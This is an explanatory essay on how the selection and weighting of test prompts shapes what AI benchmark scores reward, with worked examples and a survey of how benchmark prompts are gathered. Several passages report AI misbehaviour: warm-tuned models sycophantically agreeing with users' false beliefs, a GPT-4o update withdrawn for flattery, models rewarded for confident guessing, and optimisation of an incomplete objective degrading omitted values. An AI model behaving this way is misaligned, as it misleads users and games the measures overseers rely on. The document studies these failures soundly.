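# How the Choice of Test Prompts Decides What an AI Evaluation Score Values

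## What a prompt set is and how it becomes a score

A language model's evaluation score is usually an average over a fixed list of test inputs. If no input on the list can trigger a given failure, the model gets the same score whether or not it has that failure. Suppose an assistant tends to agree with users who are wrong. On a test of school mathematics and trivia where no user states a mistaken view, it scores the same as an otherwise identical assistant that would have objected. The people who collect the inputs therefore decide, often unintentionally, which failures count and how much.

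### From a list of prompts to one number

A prompt is the text given to a model, such as a question or a broken program to repair. The prompt set is the full list of prompts a tester runs the model on. The scoring criterion is the rule for marking a response good or bad. The tester may require the response to match a stored answer, or have a second language model check it against a list of requirements. The aggregate score is the single number calculated from these marks.

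A benchmark is a prompt set and scoring criterion that researchers share to compare models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe it as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In their example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. They also point out that the items in any benchmark are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items, which for GSM8K means that someone chose which word problems to include.

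Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. The tester collects the model's response to every prompt, marks each response, averages the marks, and compares models by their averages. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by such scores. The tester generally gives each prompt the same weight in the average, a decision that is easy to overlook but largely determines what the score values.

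People use these scores to choose a model, to approve or block a release, and to guide the development of the next model. *More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) examines the first two uses through interviews with 19 people in the United States who work in research, product development and policy. The interviewees were comfortable using scores as a sign that one model was better than another. For deployment, scores mattered mostly when they were low, because a low score could stop a model but a high one guaranteed nothing. People in product and policy work often found public benchmarks too far from their intended use, and some wrote internal ones. A private test with the right prompts may therefore catch a failure before release that a public benchmark cannot reveal. Nineteen interviews cannot establish how common that is.

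When developers use a score to guide their work, the mix of prompts shapes the model as well as the report about it. Hardy and colleagues trace this practice to the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA funded a standard evaluation of speech-to-text systems. Researchers could then measure often and pursue whatever raised the score, which the field calls hill climbing. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses scores to select among harnesses, the software around a model that turns it into an agent. For office work, it selects on the plain mean of three benchmark scores, so each benchmark counts for one third however many tasks it contains. The final reported score uses the same weighting on a separate split of the tasks. A harness that improved only on something outside those three benchmarks would gain no advantage in the selection.

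### Two conditions for a failure to count

A failure lowers a score only if some prompt triggers it and the scoring criterion then marks the response as bad.

Benchmark scores can miss a change in a model when none of the prompts test for it, as an experiment in *Nature* shows. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone and trained five language models further on the result. They then compared the warm models with the originals on three standard benchmarks, GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and AdvBench (harmful requests that a model should refuse). The scores barely changed, except that the smallest model, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 percentage points on MMLU. From these results alone, a developer would have concluded that the training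 had changed little besides tone in four of the five models.

The researchers also asked factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief, as when someone asks for the capital of France and says they think it is London. On these questions, the warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals, and 12.1 points more when the user was also emotional. The warm models also did worse on plain questions with no belief attached, by about 7.4 points on average across four other question sets, so a tester who picked those sets would have caught part of the problem. None of the three standard benchmarks is built around messages that contain a user's mistaken belief. A similar problem appeared outside the laboratory in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

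In other cases the prompts repeatedly elicit a failure, but the scoring criterion doesn't penalize it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines confident falsehoods, which the field calls hallucinations. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, so a wrong date and "I don't know" count the same in the average. A random guess at a birthday, however, has about one chance in 365 of earning the point. So of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses when unsure will outscore the one that admits its uncertainty.

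For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are marked, and they doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would be enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same case against accuracy as a measure in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. At least one prominent index now marks the two kinds of answer differently. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which sets the rules for a widely read ranking of models, uses one set of 3,000 questions to measure both accuracy, which counts for 10 percent of the index, and freedom from hallucination, which counts for 5 percent. Another of its tests gives an agent zero for a task if the agent breaks any guardrail, however much of the work it finished. Changes like these need no new prompts, but they cannot make a score reflect a failure that no prompt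 triggers.

### The score as a weighted average

Take a prompt set of n prompts and sort it into k categories, with n₁ prompts in the first, n₂ in the second, and so on. Let p₁ be the share of prompts in the first category that the model passes, p₂ the share in the second. An average over all prompts gives each prompt a weight of 1/n, so the first category controls n₁/n of the total. That share is its category weight, w₁. The aggregate score is then

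S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where the weights add up to 1. A category with no prompts has a weight of zero, and its pass rate drops out of the sum whatever the pass rate may be.

A prompt set can also miss a failure in a category that has a large weight. Half of the prompts may be factual questions, for example, without any coming from a user with a mistaken belief. In that case, p will be the same for an assistant that gives in to such users and one that doesn't.

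An invented example shows how much the weights can affect a score. Two assistants, A and B, answer three kinds of prompt: factual questions, coding tasks, and requests for advice where a good answer must disagree with the user, for instance because the user plans to stop taking a medicine they need.

| | Factual questions | Coding | Advice that calls for disagreement | Score at weights 60/40/0 | Score at weights 48/32/20 |
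|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90% | 80% | 40% | 86.0 | 76.8 |
| Assistant B | 84% | 76% | 80% | 80.8 | 80.6 |

Suppose the tester begins with 300 factual questions and 200 coding tasks. Model A passes 270 of the questions and 160 of the tasks, for a score of 430 out of 500, or 86.0 percent. Model B passes 252 questions and 152 tasks, or 80.8 percent. A leads by 5.2 points, so a company choosing between them on this score would take A.

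Now the tester adds 125 advice prompts and keeps everything else. The set has grown to 625 prompts, and the weights have become 48, 32 and 20 percent. A passes 50 of the new prompts and B passes 100. The totals are 480 for A and 504 for B, or 76.8 percent against 80.6. B leads, although neither model has changed and every earlier response still has its earlier mark. (The order flips well before advice reaches a fifth of the prompts, at a share of about 11.5 percent.)

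### What kind of judgment the weights express

In the second mix, losing one point on advice lowers the score by 0.20, and gaining about 0.42 points on factual questions restores it. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove the general result for indices that rank countries. If one component of a weighted sum falls by one unit, the rise in a second component needed to keep the total unchanged is the first component's weight divided by the second's, whatever the starting levels.

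A weight in a model's score therefore does not measure importance in the ordinary sense, although Munda and Nardo find that people who build indices usually treat it as if it did. Strength in one area can also make up for weakness in another, with no minimum required in the weaker area. In Munda and Nardo's example, a sustainability index of this form lets economic growth offset any amount of environmental destruction. An assistant's coding can offset bad advice in the same way, up to the limit of a perfect coding score. In the first mix above, the exchange rate for advice is zero, which a developer would be unlikely to choose on purpose. A's advice score could fall from 40 percent to zero, and A would keep its 86.0 without improving elsewhere.

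No measurement can settle how many correct programs make up for one piece of harmful advice. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) holds that "weights are essentially value judgements" whichever technique produces them, and that weighting everything equally is still a choice of weights. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) argues that the choice and weighting of machine learning tasks depend on which abilities people want to encourage, and that there is no value-neutral way to build a leaderboard. It cites *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) as a broad benchmark that is open about this. The benchmark's documentation acknowledges that the priorities among its test scenarios are fundamentally subjective.

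Ailem and colleagues argue that weighting prompts equally assumes they are a random sample of what people really ask, that benchmarks generally are not such samples, and that the right distribution varies with the use. A tutoring company and a law firm, for example, would need different samples. With a perfect sample, the weights would match how often each kind of request occurs, which is a matter of fact. Weighting by frequency alone would still be a judgment, because a plain average counts one dangerous answer about medicine exactly as much as one wrong date in a history question.

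Usually nobody announces such a decision, because the weights depend on which prompts were available to collect. If one source yields 10,000 trivia questions and another yields 50 conversations about personal trouble, a plain average gives the trivia 200 times the weight. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares the contents of Chatbot Arena, MixEval and MMLU, all of which people use to summarise a model's general ability. Questions on the humanities and social sciences make up 25.5 percent of Chatbot Arena and more than half of each of the other two. Tasks that concern values or alignment make up less than 0.30 percent of MixEval, so if every prompt counts equally, a model could fail all of them and lose less than a third of a percentage point. An automatic classifier produced these labels, and it mislabels roughly three items in a hundred on this dimension, so the exact figure is unreliable,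 but the share would be small even if it were several times larger.

Some evaluations do publish their weights. *AlphaEval* (2026), which tests agents on work from six occupational domains, averages scores within each domain and then across domains. Its 11 human resources tasks therefore count as much in total as its 23 procurement and operations tasks. *AlphaEval* gives the reason that an agent ready for production should be competent in every domain. A reader who disagrees can recompute the score. Artificial Analysis likewise gives knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of its index each. In science, 40 problems from a test called CritPt carry 10 percent of the index. The 1,000 questions from another test, HLE-Diamond, also carry 10 percent, so one CritPt problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. None of the nine tests in the index is about personal advice,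 which therefore has zero weight, as in the first mix above, but anyone can see that from the published list.

*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out office tasks, says that anyone who reports a weighted score must state where the weights came from and at what level they apply. It separates weights on the requirements within a task from weights on whole tasks. Among the benchmarks it covers, PRBench gives each requirement a value between −10 and 10, so undesirable content lowers the score. OmegaUse-OfficeVal weights whole tasks by the human working time they take or by an estimate of their price. That choice is also a judgment, and it would give little weight to a short, high-stakes conversation.

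The mix of prompts also matters in preference datasets, which give two or more responses to each prompt and record which one people preferred. Developers use these datasets both to train models and to test them, so the choice of prompts affects what a model learns as well as how it scores.

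## What follows mathematically from a fixed mix of prompts

Once a tester fixes the prompts, the category weights in the aggregate score S are the same for every model.

A category with zero weight cannot change the score, and one with a small weight can barely change it. If a category has five of a test's 500 prompts, its weight is 1 percent, so a model that went from passing all five to failing all five would lose one percentage point. With a pass rate around 80 percent, the random choice of prompts typically shifts the score by about 1.8 points in either direction (the standard error), so anyone who looks only at the total could easily mistake the loss for noise.

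### Where the order of two models flips

A model's lead over a rival is its advantage in each category multiplied by that category's weight, summed over all categories. If the model does at least as well as the rival in every category, no choice of weights can put the rival ahead. The mix decides the order only when each model is better at something, as with assistants A and B in the earlier example. A was 6 points better on factual questions and 4 points better on coding, while B was 40 points better on advice that calls for disagreement. With no advice prompts in the test, A led by 5.2 points.

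Now let advice take a share s of the test, while factual questions and coding keep their ratio of 60 to 40. Factual questions and coding together contribute 5.2 × (1 − s) points to A's lead, and advice takes away 40 × s points. The assistants tie when

5.2 × (1 − s) = 40 × s, which gives s = 5.2 / 45.2, or about 11.5 percent.

That means adding 65 advice prompts to the original 500 questions and tasks. A then passes 430 + 26 = 456 prompts, and B passes 404 + 52 = 456. If any more advice prompts are added, B leads.

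More generally, if one model leads by d points on the existing categories and trails by g points on a new one, the order flips when the new category's share passes d / (d + g). If B had been only 10 points better on advice, the order would have flipped at 34 percent, after 260 new prompts. A ranking is easiest to reverse when two models score close together on the categories that make up most of the test and far apart on one that has few prompts.

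### The severity that a mix implies

To judge whether a set of weights is a good one, a tester needs something to compare it with. One candidate is the harm a model does in real use. For each category, let a be its prevalence (the share of real conversations that belong to it), c the severity of one failure, and f the model's failure rate, which is 1 − p. The expected harm per conversation is

H = a₁c₁f₁ + a₂c₂f₂ + … + aₖcₖfₖ

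and the share of the score that the model loses is

1 − S = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ.

If every weight is proportional to prevalence times severity, ranking models by score gives the same order as ranking them by harm. With any other weights, the test can rank two models in the wrong order, provided that pass rates can vary independently across categories. Suppose a test has two equally weighted categories, but each extra point of failure in category 1 does three times as much harm as one in category 2. A developer changes a model so that it fails 1 point more often in category 1 and 2 points less often in category 2. The score rises by half a point, but harm also rises, because the change adds three units of harm and removes two.

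By the same rule, dividing a category's weight in the test by its prevalence in real use gives the severity that the tester has, in effect, assigned to its failures, up to a common scale. If a category makes up 10 percent of the test and 0.1 percent of real use, the ratio is 100, so its failures count as 100 times as severe as those in a category with equal shares in both. If the test copies real use exactly, all failures count as equally severe. A category that occurs in real use but has no test prompts has an implied severity of zero.

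Suppose that factual questions make up 60 percent of the two assistants' real use, coding 38 percent and advice that calls for disagreement 2 percent. Dividing the test's weights of 48, 32 and 20 percent by these shares gives 0.8, 0.84 and 10, so one piece of bad advice counts as about 12 times as bad as a wrong fact. A tester can also calculate how severe bad advice would have to be for the assistants to be equally harmful. A's advantage on facts and coding is 6 × 60 + 4 × 38 = 512 units, and its disadvantage on advice is 40 × 2 = 80 units multiplied by the severity. The two balance at a severity of 512 / 80 = 6.4. Someone who thinks bad advice is more than 6.4 times as harmful as a factual or coding error should prefer B, and someone who thinks it is less harmful than that should prefer A. It is easier to argue about this threshold than about what percentage of a test should be advice.

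The rule covers all possible models, but real models that do well in one category often do well in others, so a test with the wrong weights may still rank the available models correctly. The rule also assumes that failures within a category are equally severe and that the test prompts in each category resemble the ones people send.

A further complication arises when developers train toward the score. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a designer who publishes the weights and a lab that responds by spending effort on training. Effort is costly, its results are partly random, and the lab dislikes risk. For a test with a single item, the weight that does society the most good is

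weight = value × m / (m + r × v)

where value is what society gains from a better result on the item, m measures how cheaply training improves it, v is the random variation in the result, and r is the lab's aversion to risk. Without random variation the weight equals the value, as in the harm rule. When r × v is as large as m, the weight falls to half the value. Two equally harmful failures can therefore deserve different weights, if training removes one of them cheaply and dependably and the other only at great cost or by luck.

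Haupt and colleagues also estimated these quantities for a widely used collection of multiple-choice tests. Results on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, whose designers selected items to fool earlier models, varied more than results on the other tests between training runs that differed only in random seed. The formula gives such items less weight than equally valuable items with steadier results. To estimate value, the researchers used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they want AI to take over or help with. Few test items involved those tasks, and other tests scored higher on this measure than all the mathematics benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that workers' wishes leave out consumers, students and safety, so a different definition of value could change the ranking.

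### Failures that a test excludes and failures that it misses by luck

A test can miss a problem because its method of collecting prompts could never produce the trigger, or because the trigger was rare and didn't come up. The score looks the same either way, but drawing more prompts by the same method helps only in the second case.

Let q be the chance that one randomly drawn conversation reveals the failure. The chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, q is 0.0001. If the collection method excludes the trigger, q is zero, and the draws will always miss the failure, however large n is.

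| Number of prompts | Chance of missing a failure that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations | Chance of missing a failure whose trigger the method excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 100% |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 100% |

So a test of 1,000 random prompts, a respectable size for a benchmark, misses this failure about nine times in ten. An assistant that handles a million conversations a day would produce it about 100 times a day.

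If n random prompts produce no failures, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 0.05, where q is the failure rate, and solving for q, which gives almost exactly 3/n when n is large. For 1,000 prompts with no failures, the limit is 0.3 percent, which still allows 3,000 failures a day in a system that handles a million conversations a day.

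The limit holds only for the source the tester drew the prompts from. If a model answers a thousand exam questions without a dangerous answer, the limit applies to its answers to exam questions, but not to its answers when a frightened person asks about a medicine. The draws must also be independent. If the 1,000 prompts are 100 prompts in ten wordings each, and the wording doesn't affect the failure, the chance of missing it rises from 90.5 to 99 percent.

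A failure is much easier to find if we know which kind of conversation tends to produce it. Suppose it occurs in one tenth of the conversations of a recognisable kind, which makes up one thousandth of real use. The overall rate is again 1 in 10,000, but 30 prompts of that kind would reveal the failure with a probability of about 96 percent, while random sampling would need 30,000 prompts for roughly the same assurance. Even when a random sample does reveal the failure, the aggregate score barely shows it, because one failed prompt in 1,000 lowers the score by a tenth of a point.

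### Near-duplicate prompts and scores that correct for them

Repeated prompts also distort the ranking, because each copy adds weight to whatever the original tested. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three programs.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of three | Near-copy of task 3 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program X | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86.0 | 77 | 83.8 |
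| Program Y | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85.0 | 84 | 84.8 |
| Program Z | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84.0 | 98 | 87.5 |

On three tasks, X ranks first and Z last. Adding a fourth task that is only a slight variant of task 3 reverses the order, because the skill both tasks measure then makes up half the score instead of a third.

Duplicate models similarly distort ratings when models compete head to head. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three programs beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and all have a rating of zero under Elo, the chess system that turns wins and losses into a number. Adding a second copy of one program moves the other two to −63 and +63. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how producers could exploit noisy rankings of this kind by entering several versions of a model.

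Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to make scores immune to copies. The method takes its weights from a game in which one player chooses a mixture of models to get a high score, and an opponent chooses a mixture of tasks to keep that score low. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mixture. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with the most evenly spread mixtures. The opponent's mixture at equilibrium supplies the task weights, and each model's Nash average is its score under those weights.

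For the three original tasks in the table, the equilibrium puts about 70 percent of the weight on task 1, 30 percent on task 3 and none on task 2. X and Z tie at 85.06, and Y follows at 85.00. Adding the near-copy changes none of these numbers. An exact copy of task 3 would share the original's 30 percent, since a duplicate task gives the opponent no new option. Balduzzi and colleagues prove this invariance in general and conclude that testers can include every task they have without worrying about redundancy.

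Nash averaging still involves a value judgment, because it gives weight to tasks that are hard for the best available models, whether or not those tasks matter to anyone. Suppose the three categories for assistants A and B are the tasks. Both assistants score lower on coding than on factual questions, so the opponent never chooses factual questions. The equilibrium weights are 91 percent for coding, 9 percent for advice and zero for facts, and the assistants tie at 76.4. Factual questions might make up more than half of real use, yet they no longer affect the score, and a new model with different weaknesses could change the weights again.

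Balduzzi and colleagues tried the method on published results for 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari games. The human tied with the best programs, so the researchers suggested that the usual set of games favours skills that programs have. They also note two drawbacks of the method. Users lose control of the weights, though they may have good reason to want different ones, and the results are only as good as the data.

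A successor method, presented in *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025), changes the game so that a task gets no weight just for being difficult. One player picks a model, another picks a rival model, and a third picks a task. Each model player's payoff is their model's score on the task minus the rival's. The task player's payoff is the size of that gap, whichever model is ahead, so this player looks for tasks that separate the models. A solution is a joint plan from which no player would gain by committing to one fixed choice instead. A model's rating is the expected gain from switching to it, which is never above zero at a solution. The method selects the solution that makes these gains as low as possible. Adding copies of models or tasks does not change the ratings.

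Marris and colleagues applied this to August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Four models tied for first place, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each was strong at something different. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was strong at generating code, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising. The researchers consider a tie the right answer when no model is best at everything and nobody has specified which strengths matter.

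Nash averaging and deviation ratings give different results when all models share a failure. Suppose every model scores 20 percent on conversations with a user who is wrong, and higher on everything else. Under Nash averaging, the opponent puts all the weight on those conversations, and every model ties at 20 percent. Under deviation ratings, those conversations contribute nothing because every model scores the same on them, so the failure doesn't affect the ranking, even though it may be the most harmful one. Neither result depends on how common or severe the failure is.

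Both methods also take an existing table of results as input. They can shift weight between the tasks in the table, but they can't give weight to a task that nobody included.

### What happens to untested behaviour when developers optimise the score

So far the weights have changed while the models stayed the same. If a developer instead changes a model to raise its score, the categories outside the test may get worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this for a machine with an incomplete objective. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the objective covers only J of them. More of any attribute is always better for people, and every attribute has a minimum. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, and raising any attribute leaves less room to raise the others.

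Their first theorem states that if the machine optimises the objective completely and settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could get a higher score by lowering it a little and using the freed room to raise an attribute in the objective, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If all four are at 5, the total is 20 and the squares sum to exactly 100, so one attribute can rise only if another falls. Suppose the objective counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. Maximizing the objective then sets those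 two at about 7.1 each and the others at zero. The sum of revenue and engagement rises from 10 to 14.1, while total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can grow without limit. The first is, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every value, the set of feasible states with at least that value must be compact.) The second is that at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds if the value gained per unit of resource shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows, value and resource use are each a sum over the attributes, and each unit of increase in an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resource. Pass rates cannot fall below zero, so the loss for a test cannot exceed the harm a model does when it fails every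 untested prompt.

Applying the theorems to language models takes several assumptions that may fail. The most doubtful is that every gain on the test must come with a loss elsewhere. Training often improves several abilities at once, and the model from Haupt and colleagues allows for this. Suppose a test counts only item 1, and a unit of training effort raises item 1 by one point and item 2 by half a point. A lab that trains for the score will then improve item 2 as well. If the same training instead lowers item 2 by half a point, the score won't show the loss. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, warm-tone training did harm of this sort that the three standard benchmarks didn't show. The mathematics doesn't settle whether good behaviour carries over to untested prompts, so this has to be checked case by case.

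Developers also stop well short of complete optimisation, and they change their tests. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that both can help. If the machine must keep the attributes omitted from its objective unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. A developer does something similar by rejecting any update that lowers scores on a separate set of safety prompts, although this protects only what those prompts cover. The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly so that it covers the attributes people currently care about most, relative to the resources they require. Each step then improves the outcome, provided that the machine wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to keep up.

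The weights also affect which capabilities competing developers invest in. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who divide investment among capabilities to raise their win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that their model wins. The reward for improving in a category is proportional to its weight, so a category with zero weight brings no direct reward. But developers need not divide their effort in proportion to the weights. In one numerical example, two developers with very different production methods face weights of 35 and 65 percent, and both end up with roughly fourteen times as much capability in the heavier category as in the lighter one.

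How a leaderboard counts quality can matter as much as which prompts it contains. In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) consider users who choose a model for each task and usually, but not always, pick the better one. In one of their examples, there are two tasks, and an existing model is worth 5 on both. A developer with 12 units of quality to distribute can put 6 on each task and win 73 percent of the time on both. Putting all 12 on one task wins 99 percent of the time there and about 1 percent on the other, for an average of 50 percent. A developer who cares about win rate will therefore prefer the even split. Under the same choice probabilities, users would get a total value of about 17.0 from having the specialised model alongside the old one, but only 11.5 with the even split.

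The reason is that a win counts once, however large the margin. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a sufficiently strong new model maximises its overall win rate by winning equally often on every task, and that multiplying each win by the quality of the winning answer would reward specialisation instead. A weaker entrant, with 8 units instead of 12, wins more often by specialising. The benefit of specialisation to users also depends on their switching models between tasks. Someone who relies on one assistant for everything would be badly served by a model with 12 units at one task and none at the other.

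Evidence from a real leaderboard is more mixed than the win-rate argument might suggest. Raman and colleagues examined data from March 2024 to September 2026 for eight categories of LM Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. Developers tended to catch up where they were behind, and those 10 rating points further behind tended to improve by 4.8 points more at their next release. But the researchers found little sign that all developers were converging on the same mix of strengths, and some advantages lasted through every quarter. They do not claim that the leaderboard caused these patterns. The data cover only categories that LM Arena measures, so they cannot show whether developers neglected anything else.

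Some proposals try to change the incentives directly. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) analyses a protocol called tune-before-test, in which every model gets the same preparation for a benchmark before being tested. Under mild conditions, the resulting competition has a single equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. The protocol addresses the problem of developers quietly preparing for the test, but it doesn't change the choice of tasks.

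In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose choosing the evaluation at random, because evaluators can cover only some of the capabilities that matter to society and developers can specialise in the covered ones. If an evaluator randomly draws 10 categories from a list of 100 for each test and weights them equally, every category on the list has an expected weight of 1 percent. A developer who can't predict the draw then has a reason to work on all of them. A category that isn't on the list still has a weight of zero.

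## How benchmark prompts are gathered

Benchmark designers get prompts from sources such as exams, website visitors, older benchmarks and records of paid work. Each source supplies many prompts of some kinds and hardly any of others, and this mix often determines how much weight each category has in the score.

### Sampling methods in 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues counted how often benchmark designers use each method of choosing items. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

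| Method | How the designer picks items | Benchmarks that used it at least in part | Benchmarks that used nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Takes a dataset that is already at hand | 39.3% (or 27.0%) | 12.3% |
| Targeted | Maps out the kinds of item wanted and looks for examples | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Keeps items from a larger collection that meet a stated rule | 46.2% | 10.8% |
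| Random | Defines a collection and draws from it by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

Many designers combined methods, so the shares in the third column add up to more than 100 percent. Convenience sampling has two figures because the article is inconsistent. Its results classify 12.3 percent of benchmarks as pure convenience samples and "another 27.0%" as partial ones, or 39.3 percent in total, but its recommendations give the total as 27.0 percent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, repeats the 27.0 percent figure.

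Random sampling was the least common method, used in about 76 of the 445 benchmarks. Guarantees like the rule of three require randomly drawn prompts, so for most benchmarks nobody can calculate how common an unseen failure might be, even within the source the prompts came from.

In the review, 53.4 percent of the articles included some evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. This evidence may not cover sampling, since a designer can show that the tasks are realistic without explaining why there are 300 of one kind and 20 of another. The review has no separate count of designers who explained such proportions.

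Reuse is also common, with 42.6 percent of the benchmarks taking data from earlier benchmarks and 38.2 percent using human exams or other existing material. A new benchmark can therefore inherit an old one's mix of prompts without anyone reconsidering it. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most widely used.

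### Existing exams

MMLU is the best-known benchmark made from exams. Students collected its multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). The questions cover 57 subjects, with at least 100 test questions in each. The availability of free questions even affected how the researchers grouped the subjects, because the category "Other" includes some for which thousands of free questions did not exist.

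The main score is accuracy across all questions, so a subject's weight is its share of the questions. EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for a testing toolkit, lists how many questions each subject has in the public test set.

| Subject | Questions | Weight in the score | Weight if all subjects counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 10.9% | 1.75% |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 6.4% | 1.75% |
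| Miscellaneous | 783 | 5.6% | 1.75% |
| Professional psychology | 612 | 4.4% | 1.75% |
| College mathematics | 100 | 0.7% | 1.75% |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 0.7% | 1.75% |

In MMLU, professional law has more questions than abstract algebra, statistics and elementary, high school and college mathematics combined (1,534 against 1,064). Ten subjects have exactly 100 questions each. When every question counts equally, a 10-point improvement on professional law raises the overall score by 1.09 points, slightly more than a 15-point improvement on all ten of those subjects, which raises it by 1.07. If every subject counted equally instead, the second improvement would raise the score 15 times as much as the first. It seems unlikely that anyone chose the actual weights deliberately.

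The number of test questions in MMLU is uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues give 14,079, while EvalScope and Stanford AIMS's dataset page both give 14,042. The Stanford page also lists only 13,937 distinct question texts, so about a hundred questions are repeats.

A score labelled MMLU may also come from a much smaller set of questions. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, report that the public leaderboard HELM Lite uses only five of the subjects: abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. Those five hold 514 questions, or 3.7 percent of the full test. The smaller set leaves out professional law, which has the largest weight in the full test. Mai and Liang note that scores on the two versions often differ.

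Exam writers favour problems that have one agreed answer and state every fact needed to reach it. One question in MMLU's professional medicine set lists a surgical patient's calcium, albumin and parathyroid hormone levels, and the test-taker must identify which damaged blood vessel explains them. A worried patient who writes to an assistant would probably mention none of these levels, and a good reply might begin by asking for them. Exam writers also adapt problems to human candidates. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition whose writers choose numbers that are easy to work with because calculators are forbidden. Success on those problems doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

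### Volunteer visitors

Designers can let people ask whatever they like instead of using exam questions. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a free website where visitors type any prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. The researchers offered no preset prompts, to encourage variety. Between April 2023 and January 2024, they collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

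The weights here depend on who visits and what they feel like typing, rather than on a designer's choices. About 77 percent of the conversations were in English and 5 percent in Chinese, with every other language below 2 percent. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so failures that develop only over a long exchange had little chance to appear. Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and warned that this might skew the mix of prompts.

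Later data support the warning. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30 percent of the prompts were about software development and AI. More than 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", and visitors picked a winner in 79 percent of those cases, although the two replies were often nearly the same. The popular trick question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" appeared 205 times. The site counts every vote equally, and 205 is about twice the number of questions in a small MMLU subject.

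Chiang and colleagues had judged their prompts to be diverse because an automatic method found 600 topic clusters, the largest holding only 1 percent of the prompts. Prompts can be diverse in this sense and still be concentrated on one subject. If visitors ask mostly about programming, their prompts will form many small clusters, such as one for database queries and another for Python games, and the concentration becomes visible only when someone groups these clusters together. The combined share matters more for a score than the size of any one cluster if models that are good at one kind of programming tend to be good at the others.

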